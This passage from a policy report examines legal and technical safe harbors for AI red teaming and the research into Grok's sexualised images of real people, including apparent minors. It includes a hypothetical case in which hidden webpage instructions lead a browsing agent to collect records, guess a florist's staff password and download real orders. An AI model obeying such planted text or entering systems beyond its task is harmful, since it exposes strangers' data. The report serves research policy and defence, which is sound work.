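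Reports can also arrive faster than people can handle them. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Researchers at Alt Security told Matthews (2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*) that they had privately reported dozens of flaws in software built on a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems, and that many still had no fix. In November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported had passed its 90-day deadline without being made public, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*) points out that the new deadline is a third as long as the one those flaws had already passed.

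Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and a shorter deadline does not give them more time. Anthropic tries to help by suggesting repairs and by agreeing on a manageable pace before it sends a large batch of reports. An AI developer that invites thousands of flaw reports will face the same backlog, and a report that its model has just copied a stranger's client records could wait behind them. Developers should therefore set up a separate contact for incidents, with staff available every day who can warn the person affected before anyone has worked out how to fix the model.

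## Proposals for a safe harbor for AI research

Most of the protections that software researchers have won apply to security flaws, such as a way to get into a stranger's account through a chatbot. Getting the chatbot to coach a teenager in self-starvation probably doesn't count as finding a security flaw, so a company's promise not to sue people who find such flaws may not cover a researcher who does this.

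*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against evaluators or suspend their accounts for good-faith research. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) The paper focuses mainly on evaluators whom the companies have not invited.

### Seven developers' rules in early 2024

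To test whether a chatbot will write malware, a researcher has to ask it to write some, which usually breaks the developer's terms. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers. Six prohibited many of the tests that had already exposed faults in AI models, including jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards). The seventh, Cohere, allowed deliberate attacks if testers reported any harmful output.

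| Developer | Legal protection for researchers | Appeal against a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research; Anthropic alone decided who had acted in good faith | None found |
| Meta | Security research; Meta alone decided who had acted in good faith | None found |
| Cohere | No explicit promise | None found |
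| Google | None found | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

Anthropic's and Meta's promises would not reassure someone about to publish an embarrassing result, because the company could read the result before deciding whether its author had acted in good faith. OpenAI made the broadest promise. It had extended it to cover model-safety research in January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, but the scope remained unclear. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy exempted and got no reply.

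"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest work. It withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, but it does describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its coauthors. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him, without warning or refunds, after he showed that its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. The company's terms said that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

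### A legal promise and a technical one

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten anyone whose good-faith research followed the developer's published rules. It would waive any conflicting terms of service and treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would also give up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The developer could not be the only judge of good faith, so a researcher could defend her conduct in court.

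Under the technical safe harbor, which covers accounts, a developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, would restore accounts it had wrongly suspended, and would not refuse a project merely because the results might hurt the company. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to distinguish researchers from people posing as them. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their accounts, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension.

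They also sketch a combination of the two. Suppose a researcher registers a plan to send a chatbot 20,000 questions about self-harm in March and April. On the third day, an automatic filter suspends her account. The developer finds that her questions match the registration and restores her access. If she had been asking how to clone credit cards, the suspension would stand unless she won an appeal, which might take up to 30 days.

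The researchers published an open letter with the proposal, and more than 350 people signed it, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). The letter asked for a legal safe harbor that would "indemnify" good-faith research, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). But the proposed commitment would not require the developer to cover a researcher's losses. If someone other than the developer sued the researcher, the developer would only have to make it known that she had acted in good faith.

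### Where to send a report about an AI flaw

Researchers with legal protection still need somewhere to send their findings. In the 2025 follow-up *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and 32 co-authors asked researchers to use a standard report form and asked developers to set up disclosure programmes and safe harbors.

A researcher uses the form to record the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. Longpre and Appel, two of the authors, also recommend stating how often the bad output appears, which a screenshot would not show. A chatbot that recommends a lethal dose in 600 of 1,000 conversations needs urgent repair, while one that does so once in 1,000 may be harder to fix and easier to miss.

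Many developers offer only an email address for reporting problems. Longpre and Appel want a reporting page where a researcher can stay anonymous and still answer the developer's questions. Anonymity would help a graduate student who fears losing her account, though a developer could often identify her by searching its records for the prompts in her report.

They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that several models share. A researcher would report such a flaw once, and the center would tell the affected developers, the companies that build products on their models and any relevant government agencies, then inform the public after a delay. It would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. Because it would hold working attacks on many systems, it would need very good security.

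The centre's list of recipients before the public announcement does not include people whom a model has already harmed, though the form's designers recognised that a report needs different information once a flaw has caused harm. If a researcher reports that a model entered a bookkeeper's server, the centre should call the bookkeeper before sorting the report.

The follow-up also made the proposed legal promise more generous. Developers would refrain from legal action if there was no evidence that the researcher had broken their rules. A researcher who lost her logs in a laptop failure, for example, would keep her protection unless the developer had evidence against her.

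### The Copyright Office refuses an exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. In 2024 it considered one for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, including faults such as bias and harmful output. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, recommended refusing it in the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation.

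The Register of Copyrights called the research valuable but thought section 1201 probably did not apply to it. A banned researcher who opens a new account still enters a valid password, so she has not circumvented an access control. A jailbreak prompt passes through a chatbot's safeguards as any other prompt does. A researcher who spaces out her requests to stay within a usage limit is complying with it. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office explained in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that denying the exemption was not a judgment on the research itself.

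The refusal therefore gave researchers much of what they wanted. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra point out that a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Office's reasoning. But a court may disagree with the Office. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another federal agency, had already argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as breaking a digital lock. Researchers who break encryption for reasons other than security may still be liable under section 1201, and the ruling does not protect anyone from liability under the CFAA.

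### What developers promise now

In July 2023, several large AI companies told the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that none of the seven developers in an earlier review offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers.

Promises about security research are now common. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities and pays for some of their discoveries. IBM (2025) protects good-faith researchers but defines their work as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which would probably exclude someone who found that an IBM model ranked job applicants by race. Google excluded jailbreaks from the bounty programme it opened for its AI products in October 2025.

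Some developers pay for jailbreaks but choose who may look for them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a single method that reliably defeated certain safeguards, and OpenAI required participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes give the chosen researchers clear permission to test, but anyone else who tries the same prompts must rely on the developer's ordinary terms.

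HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published standard terms in January for organisations to adopt. An organisation that adopts them treats good-faith AI research as authorised, takes no legal action over it and exempts it from some terms of service. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne intends the terms to cover AI safety research and other work on unintended behaviour. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but its announcement named no developer that had adopted the terms.

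The announcement did not explain who settles disputes about good faith either. In *Safe Harbor*, its parallel terms for security research, HackerOne advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline and tells both sides to look to common practice if they disagree. That works better in software security, where people have debated common practice for thirty years, than in AI testing.

Some of the largest developers have made their most specific promise about evaluators in Europe. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the terms for evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

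Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified outside evaluators test their models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early enough and find nobody suitable. After release, they must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

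The same chapter rules out legal or technical retaliation against those evaluators for their testing or publications. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer cannot use it to delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) except in unusual cases. This is much better for a tester than a contract that requires written consent.

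Developers choose these evaluators from among applicants, using their own published criteria. The Code does not protect a student who tests a chatbot on her own at home. An evaluator probably could not sue a signatory for breaking the Code, though the European Commission can consider a company's compliance when enforcing the AI Act.

### Protection for auditors, with conditions

An auditor with a contract may still worry about a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company suing over an honest audit that caused its share price to fall. A small auditor could lose far more in such a case than it earned in fees, so it might turn down the most dangerous models, which most need an audit.

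Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors against both lawsuits and account suspensions, but only for people who follow established good practice, disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Anyone claiming protection would have to show that she had met these conditions. In the example of the failed laptop, she could therefore lose her protection because she had lost her logs. This rule encourages careful record-keeping, but it is harder for a hobbyist to satisfy than for a large audit firm.

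Two of the other conditions may cause trouble. Auditors of advanced AI have few established practices to follow, and Brundage and colleagues want a new oversight body to write them. They would also withhold protection from conduct that independently breaks the law. That makes sense for theft, but a tester whose agent accidentally enters a stranger's server may not know for months whether anyone broke the law.

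| Version | Whom it protects | For what conduct | On what conditions | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | Anyone who follows a developer's rules | Testing a model for any kind of flaw | Prompt reporting, respect for privacy, no damage to systems or users | The developer |
| U.S. Copyright Office, 2024 | Anyone testing an online AI service | Jailbreak prompts, new accounts, ordinary ways of handling usage limits | Valid login details | Anyone suing under section 1201, if courts agree with the Office |
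| Samwald and colleagues, 2025 | Evaluators whom a signatory selects | Testing and publishing | No deliberate disruption, data misuse, danger or threats | The signatory |
| HackerOne, 2026 | Researchers testing an adopter's systems | Good-faith AI research | The adopter must own or control the system | The adopter |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | Auditors and good-faith researchers | Testing under disclosed rules | Good practice, which the tester must prove | The developer, and others if legislators agree |

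### When the agent enters a stranger's website

Suppose a developer that has adopted HackerOne's terms sells an AI agent that can use websites. A university researcher wants to know whether text hidden on a webpage can make the agent disobey its user. She creates a webpage with some invented customer records and a hidden instruction to collect any customer records the agent can find. She asks the agent to read the page and then look up a local florist's opening hours. The agent collects the invented records. It then goes to the florist's website, finds the staff login, guesses the password and downloads 300 real orders.

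The developer has promised not to sue her for tricking the agent or for breaking its usage policy. It may still suspend her account, since HackerOne's announcement mentions only lawsuits and terms of service. If the developer had also adopted the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, it would have to make reasonable efforts to let her keep the account, as long as she had followed its rules.

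None of this binds the florist, who can bring any claim the law allows for the break-in. The developer can waive its own claims but not the florist's. A prosecutor can also investigate. The evaluator's lack of intent would help her against a criminal charge, but that defence comes from the law, not the developer's promise. Longpre and colleagues accept that developers can protect researchers only from civil claims, and recommend that governments provide any protection from prosecution.

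The company that hosts the florist's website might also block the university's network, and if the researcher keeps her own site with the same company, it might close her account. A ban from a large hosting company could disrupt her work more than losing access to one AI agent.

Under HackerOne's terms, the developer must support a researcher if outsiders bring claims over authorised research. The developer might write to the florist's lawyer to confirm that the researcher was running a legitimate test. But it could also argue that nobody had authorised her to enter the florist's website, so it owes her no help. It would have a motive to argue this, because the florist might sue the developer too, and the developer and the researcher could each reduce their share of the blame by accusing the other.

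The rules that Longpre and colleagues propose for researchers would not serve the florist well. A researcher who comes across other people's data must stop, report to the developer at once and delete every copy. Stopping helps the florist, and deleting the copies protects the customers from a second leak, but it could also destroy the only list of those affected. Researchers must also keep the details of a vulnerability confidential, usually for 90 days, and a nervous researcher might think this forbids calling the florist.

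Two additions to the promise would fix most of this. The developer could state that warning an affected person is never a breach, and that the researcher may keep one sealed copy of the records until that person knows what happened. It could also offer an indemnity, for example by paying the first $100,000 of an outsider's losses when the researcher had registered her plan and followed it, so that the florist could collect from the developer. Developers would object that researchers might become careless if someone else covered the losses, so the indemnity should exclude tests that ignored obvious precautions, such as limiting which websites the agent can visit.

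### Could a safe harbor protect malicious or careless users?

A person caught asking a chatbot for malware could claim to be a researcher. During the copyright proceeding, two organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs complained that the proposed research purposes were "effectively without any limit at all." The Register refused the exemption for other reasons, but added that she would have had serious reservations about authorising people to use companies' servers without permission, citing the risk of abuse and the cost of the computing power.

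Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor depends on what people do, which a developer or a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold the malware, or never reported the flaw, would have no protection. Laws against fraud and hacking would still apply.

This reply works well for lawsuits. Developers seldom sue ordinary misusers, so a criminal gains little from a promise not to sue. The reply is weaker for accounts, because a filter that suspends an account can interrupt an attack that a review the next month would be too late to stop. A developer should therefore keep monitoring registered researchers and exempt them from the filter only for the subjects they registered. If someone who registered a study of self-harm advice starts asking how to disable a power station, the filter should still stop her.

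Registration could exclude independent researchers. In the sketch by Longpre and colleagues, a developer considers whether an account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution. An artist working alone would fail that test, such as Southen, whose suspensions are the best documented in their paper. A nonprofit that vouched for independent researchers could reduce the problem, if it had the staff to check their plans.

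The EU Code's conditions mostly concern deliberate misconduct, so an evaluator who negligently left a network open might still be protected from retaliation. That is tolerable because the developer agreed to the terms and gives up only its own claims. A law that also cancelled the florist's claims would be much worse. Brundage and colleagues warn of a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor pays for harm within the scope of an audit. If the law excused the researcher and the developer successfully blamed her, the florist would bear the whole loss. Legislators can avoid this by protecting testers from developers and leaving outsiders' claims intact.

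Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of wider research outweigh the risk of misuse, but acknowledge that the question needs more evidence. A developer could provide some by offering the technical safe harbor to a few hundred registered researchers for a year and publishing how many abused it.

### How strong is the evidence of a chilling effect?

The clearest documented case of account suspensions limiting research comes from *MasterKey*, a study of jailbreaks. *MasterKey* left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions and partly because Ernie worked better in Chinese than in English. Ernie received only a smaller test. The same team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

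Southen's case is stronger evidence of retaliation than of deterrence. Midjourney banned him after he first reported his results, then banned the two additional accounts he opened to finish the project, but he still completed the work. The other suspensions that Longpre and colleagues mention could be more serious, but nobody outside the group can judge them without details.

Most of the remaining evidence is people describing their fears. Boucher, an independent researcher, told the Copyright Office that the lack of a safe harbor had "a real chilling effect", in a submission that also documented a case he had investigated. In its *Ex Parte Letter* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council argued that the number of people who had signed the open letter showed a high likelihood of such an effect. The signatures show that the concern was widespread, but not that the signatories had dropped projects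 because of legal risk.

Longpre and colleagues also cited OpenAI's argument, in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*, that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT. This shows that a developer already being sued will describe unwelcome testing as hacking, but it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a university that was not suing it.

The U.S. Copyright Office found no concrete example of research that section 1201 had deterred, and it pointed to many published studies of commercial chatbots. NTIA gave more weight to researchers' own statements. The Office was right to want examples before changing a law, but its finding covers only section 1201. It accepted that account controls had caused some difficulty in both the Baidu and Midjourney cases.

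Published studies also reveal little about unpublished ones. Longpre and colleagues based much of their account on conversations with people who already did this research, and they acknowledge that they missed those who had stayed away. The conversations suggest that some researchers choose milder projects, such as testing text when images would be more revealing. Researchers also favoured Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account. Fear of suspension probably explains part of that preference, but downloadable models also allow deeper experiments.

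There is reasonable evidence that developers have suspended researchers, some evidence that suspensions have narrowed research, and little direct evidence that the threat of a lawsuit has stopped any research. The technical safe harbor is therefore more urgent than the legal one. The legal one is still worth having, because it would place almost no burden on an honest developer, and a single lawsuit could frighten many researchers who have not been frightened so far. Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A university could ask its researchers to list the AI tests they planned and then dropped in the past two years, with the date and reason for each.

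### Did the pauses of 2026 reduce useful testing?

After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute paused or restricted hacking tests. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking it to stop the type of test that had led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of these pauses happened because the tests had harmed or endangered strangers and the testers stopped to fix the tests, so they were not a chilling effect in the usual sense. The pauses delayed research, but it would be hard to blame that on rules meant to protect the public. The attorneys general's letter is closer to a chilling effect, because officials who could take OpenAI to court asked the company to stop a type of test rather than run it more safely.

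For about two months, the pauses made the British government less likely to discover that a new model could carry out a dangerous attack. Nobody has published how many tests the institute or the companies cancelled or postponed, so the size of this effect is unknown. Other useful work continued, including METR's study of Anthropic's research and the simulated reruns of the institute's failed test.

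Tighter conditions may affect results for longer than the pauses did, because a model tested without the internet may seem less dangerous than it is. Testers can recover some realism by giving the model copies of public websites, or by letting it read live pages but not log in or send anything. A model could still fail a task in such a test but succeed in the real world by persuading a stranger to help. This is hard to measure safely because a realistic test needs real strangers, who would have to agree to take part.

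The incidents' effect on uninvited evaluators is less clear. A student planning to test a web-browsing agent in September 2026 had just read about subpoenas and a presidential order to prioritise prosecutions for AI hacking. She may have decided to study something else, or blocked the agent from visiting sites she did not own. Blocking those sites would hardly have limited her study, and would have protected her better than any promise from the developer.

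## Grok's sexual images: testing without permission

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there, to alter photographs of real people, some of them children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results as public replies. Nonprofits, journalists and an independent researcher examined these images, though neither X nor xAI had asked outsiders to do so.

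### Four counts of the images

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January 2026. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content, and used Google's Gemini model to classify the apparent age, gender and clothing of the people in each image. Gemini classified 53% of the images as showing someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and most of those people as women. About 2% of all the images showed somebody who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked that group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

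Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), watched Grok's account for 24 hours in early January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and child safety, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's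 table, in which 12,995 of the 20,000 images were sexualised.

| Count | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 8 days | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours | Suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million |

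The percentages differ mainly because the sources used different categories, but the totals are fairly consistent. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day and the newspaper's to about 200,000. The Center's figure for women was almost two million, which is close to the newspaper's figure but covers two more days.

With a random sample of 20,000 images, sampling error would change the Center's figure of 65% by less than one percentage point either way. Its estimate for children, which heise online's *Analyses* gives as more than 23,000, is much less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone would allow a true figure from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

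The sorting model could also be wrong. Red Hot Cyber reports that it scored 95% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that belonged in the category with the share of the category's images that the model found. That is good enough for a category containing most of the sample, but poor for one containing one image in 200, where a few false alarms per thousand images could double the count. The Center's staff therefore checked by hand every image the model had flagged as showing a child. This removed false alarms but would not have found children the model had taken for adults, so the true number may be higher.

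None of the four counts measured consent. The Center said its analysis could not establish whether the people shown had agreed, or whether the original picture was already sexualised. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* repeats this caveat. Bouchaud's data on the requests suggest that consent was rare. About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to an original post by someone else. But only about a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok asked for an image, and the author of the original post is not always the person in the photograph.

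Later writers have sometimes claimed more than the counts support. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center had counted sexualised images of children, a wider category that includes children in bikinis, and many of the images counted may not meet the legal definition of such material. Testers can't control how others use their figures, but they can state what was counted each time they publish one.

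### What X and the regulators did

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January after two members of parliament complained, three days before AI Forensics published anything. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes what followed. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The next day X limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and by 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

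On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The large estimates did not prompt most of these cases. X had already restricted Grok twice when the Center and *The New York Times* published theirs. Ordinary news reports and complaints from the people in the pictures probably had more influence in the first fortnight. AI Forensics' count came early enough to influence Ofcom and the Commission, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) refers only to "widespread reports".

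Outside evidence was more useful for checking X's fixes. AI Forensics repeated its count and found that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. It concluded that X had added some safeguards. The move to paid access may explain part of the fall, because verified users' share of image generations rose from 22% to virtually all, and paying users may ask for different things. AI Forensics also found that Grok's separate website and app still produced far more explicit material than the account on X did, which a regulator could not have learned from X's announcement alone.

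Reuters also tested the fixes and found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a finding against X over Grok. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content, after X had changed how it keeps pornography from users who have not proved their age. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also demand internal records, which outside researchers cannot do, so Ofcom will have to establish what X knew. Vergnolle points out, and anybody could check, that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, and that none of them had assessed Grok.

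### X Corp. sues the Center

X Corp., which owned X, had already sued the Center in San Francisco in July 2023 over earlier research into hate speech and misinformation on the network. The Center had collected posts automatically (known as scraping), which X's terms forbade. X also alleged that the Center had used another organisation's login to reach X data held by Brandwatch, a company that sells analysis of social media. It claimed breach of contract, violation of the federal hacking law (the CFAA), and interference with its contract with Brandwatch. It asked for at least tens of millions of dollars, mostly for advertising it said it had lost.

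X argued that the Center had taken data without permission and used it selectively to make misleading claims that scared advertisers away. This argument has some merit. Limits on scraping protect people who later delete a post and stop other companies from copying the whole site. A campaigning group has a reason to prefer an alarming sample, and a company can't respond to a statistic if it doesn't know which posts it is based on. The Center's position was weakest on the Brandwatch login, because whoever lent it had no obvious right to do so.

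Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X had sought the money it lost because advertisers believed the reports, but it had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the Center's statements were false. Breyer held that the publications, not any breach of the scraping rules, had caused that loss. He struck out the state-law claims under California's statute against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues.

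The CFAA claim failed for a different reason. X said it had spent money finding out what the Center had accessed, but Breyer ruled that such costs count only if they relate to technological harm, and the Center had not damaged or altered any data. A shop would have a much better claim if a model had deleted its orders.

The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in support of the Center that companies should not use contract claims to win damages for harm to their reputation, according to its *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. Breyer largely agreed. But he did not rule that researchers may scrape X, and a company that could prove direct harm, such as an overloaded server, might still win. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on the appeal appears to be public.

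Breyer's decision may not protect researchers elsewhere. In November 2024 X changed its terms to send disputes to courts in Texas, where federal judges do not apply the state's version of the California statute. The new terms also charged $15,000 for every million posts viewed beyond a daily limit. AI Forensics' 70,000 posts and images would have been far below that limit.

X is also suing Media Matters, an American media watchdog, for defamation in Ireland. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked the Irish case, ruling that Media Matters had waited too long to request the order (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). A voluntary safe harbor could stop this kind of suit only if X offered one.

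There is some evidence that these conditions have reduced research. In a September 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, researchers reported cancelling, pausing or changing more than 100 studies of X, and most respondents feared a lawsuit. X had also begun charging high prices for data that academics used to get free, which probably stopped more projects than the fear of being sued did. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says X blocked research by the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images made with tools other than Grok. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

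### The visa action against Imran Ahmed

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans, including the Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed. Ahmed is British, lives in New York as a permanent resident, and has an American wife and child. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that their presence in the country had potentially serious consequences for US foreign policy, according to Arab News' *Judge grants injunction blocking US from detaining British anti-disinformation activist*. The administration argued that the five had pressed American companies to suppress Americans' lawful opinions. A government can reasonably object to foreign pressure on speech at home, but Ahmed mostly published research and urged companies and legislators to act on it, which the Constitution protects when a resident does it.

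Ahmed sued the next day, arguing that the government was using immigration law to punish him for his research. On Christmas Day Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred officials from detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). Vile notes in *Imran Ahmed and the Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2026) that the order took no position on the First Amendment. The case appears to have no public final ruling.

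In a second lawsuit, brought by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, Judge James Boasberg blocked the State Department on 14 July 2026 from enforcing the underlying policy until he decides the case. Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026) explains that the policy authorised immigration investigations of foreigners who work on subjects such as misinformation, fact-checking and content moderation. These researchers could lose the order's protection when he rules.

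The visa action came before the Center's work on Grok, so it was not a response to that work, and it did not stop the Center from publishing four weeks later. But Ahmed had lawyers and a well-known organisation behind him. A foreign doctoral student who needs a visa to finish a degree has more to lose and less help, and no promise from an AI developer would protect her from her host government.

### Images a tester may not keep

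Most of the evidence in this case was legal to keep, but making or knowingly keeping suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can be a crime whatever the reason. A tester who follows the usual advice to preserve evidence can therefore be prosecuted for keeping this material.

US federal law on child sexual abuse imagery covers computer-made images that an ordinary viewer could not tell from a photograph, and images altered so that an identifiable child appears in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the First Amendment protects some entirely invented images if they are not obscene. Grok was altering photographs, and images made from a real child's photograph have a much weaker claim to that protection. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who researches this subject at Stanford, warned before the Grok episode that open-source models could already produce explicit images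 that people routinely mistake for real ones (Pfefferkorn, *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*).

Federal law has no general exception for research. It has a narrow defence for someone who possessed fewer than three images, let nobody but the police see them, and promptly either destroyed them or reported them and gave the police access. The defendant has to prove all of this. If the 30 images that Bouchaud found had met the American definition, someone holding them in the United States would have had too many to use this defence.

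A researcher who downloads 20,000 unsorted images may hold an illegal one without knowing it. The offence requires knowledge, so her legal risk rises sharply when she recognises what she has. She should stop opening the files and should not take a screenshot, send the image to a colleague or upload it to another AI model for a second opinion. She can write down the web address, the account and the time, and report them to the national hotline, which is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's CyberTipline in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. She should ask a lawyer the same day whether to delete her copy or hand it to the police. The investigation need not depend on her copy, because US law requires online services to report and preserve apparent abuse material that they know about.

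In January, AI Forensics found images of people it suspected were minors among about 2,000 conversations with Grok. It reported the images to the French authorities and to Point de Contact, a French hotline whose reports platforms must prioritize under EU law.

A developer can be in a worse position than an outside observer, because thoroughly testing its own model might create the illegal image. The developer can run part of the test safely by disconnecting the image generator and checking only whether the filter refuses a request. An uninvited evaluator cannot disconnect the generator in someone else's product. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry body called the Tech Coalition, recommends realistic tests that stay within the law, with reporting procedures agreed in advance.

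In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn says that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its state law, but that does not protect testers from federal charges. She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for companies that test their models for child sexual abuse material. After the Grok episode, she renewed the call in a newspaper essay, comparing the safe harbor to the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research (Newser). OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* also asks for a good-faith safe harbor, but in state law, which would leave the federal risk in place.

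A badly written law could let an offender claim to have been testing a model, and a test that produces abuse images of a recognisable child harms that child even if only a few people see them. Congress could limit both risks by requiring testers to get approval beforehand, use no photographs of real children, and destroy the output within hours.

Legal risk does not explain what happened with Grok. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but doubts that xAI was much interested in a safer model. The evidence favours that doubt. According to AI Forensics, simple requests were enough to get sexual images. xAI could have lawfully tested Grok on photographs of consenting adult employees and discovered that it would undress people. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most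 of 2025.

### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed the kind of protection that Pfefferkorn wants. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) explains that developers could not safely test whether their own systems would make child sexual abuse images, because making one was an offence even in a test. The proposal would let "authorised testers" from technology companies and child-protection charities check a model before its release.

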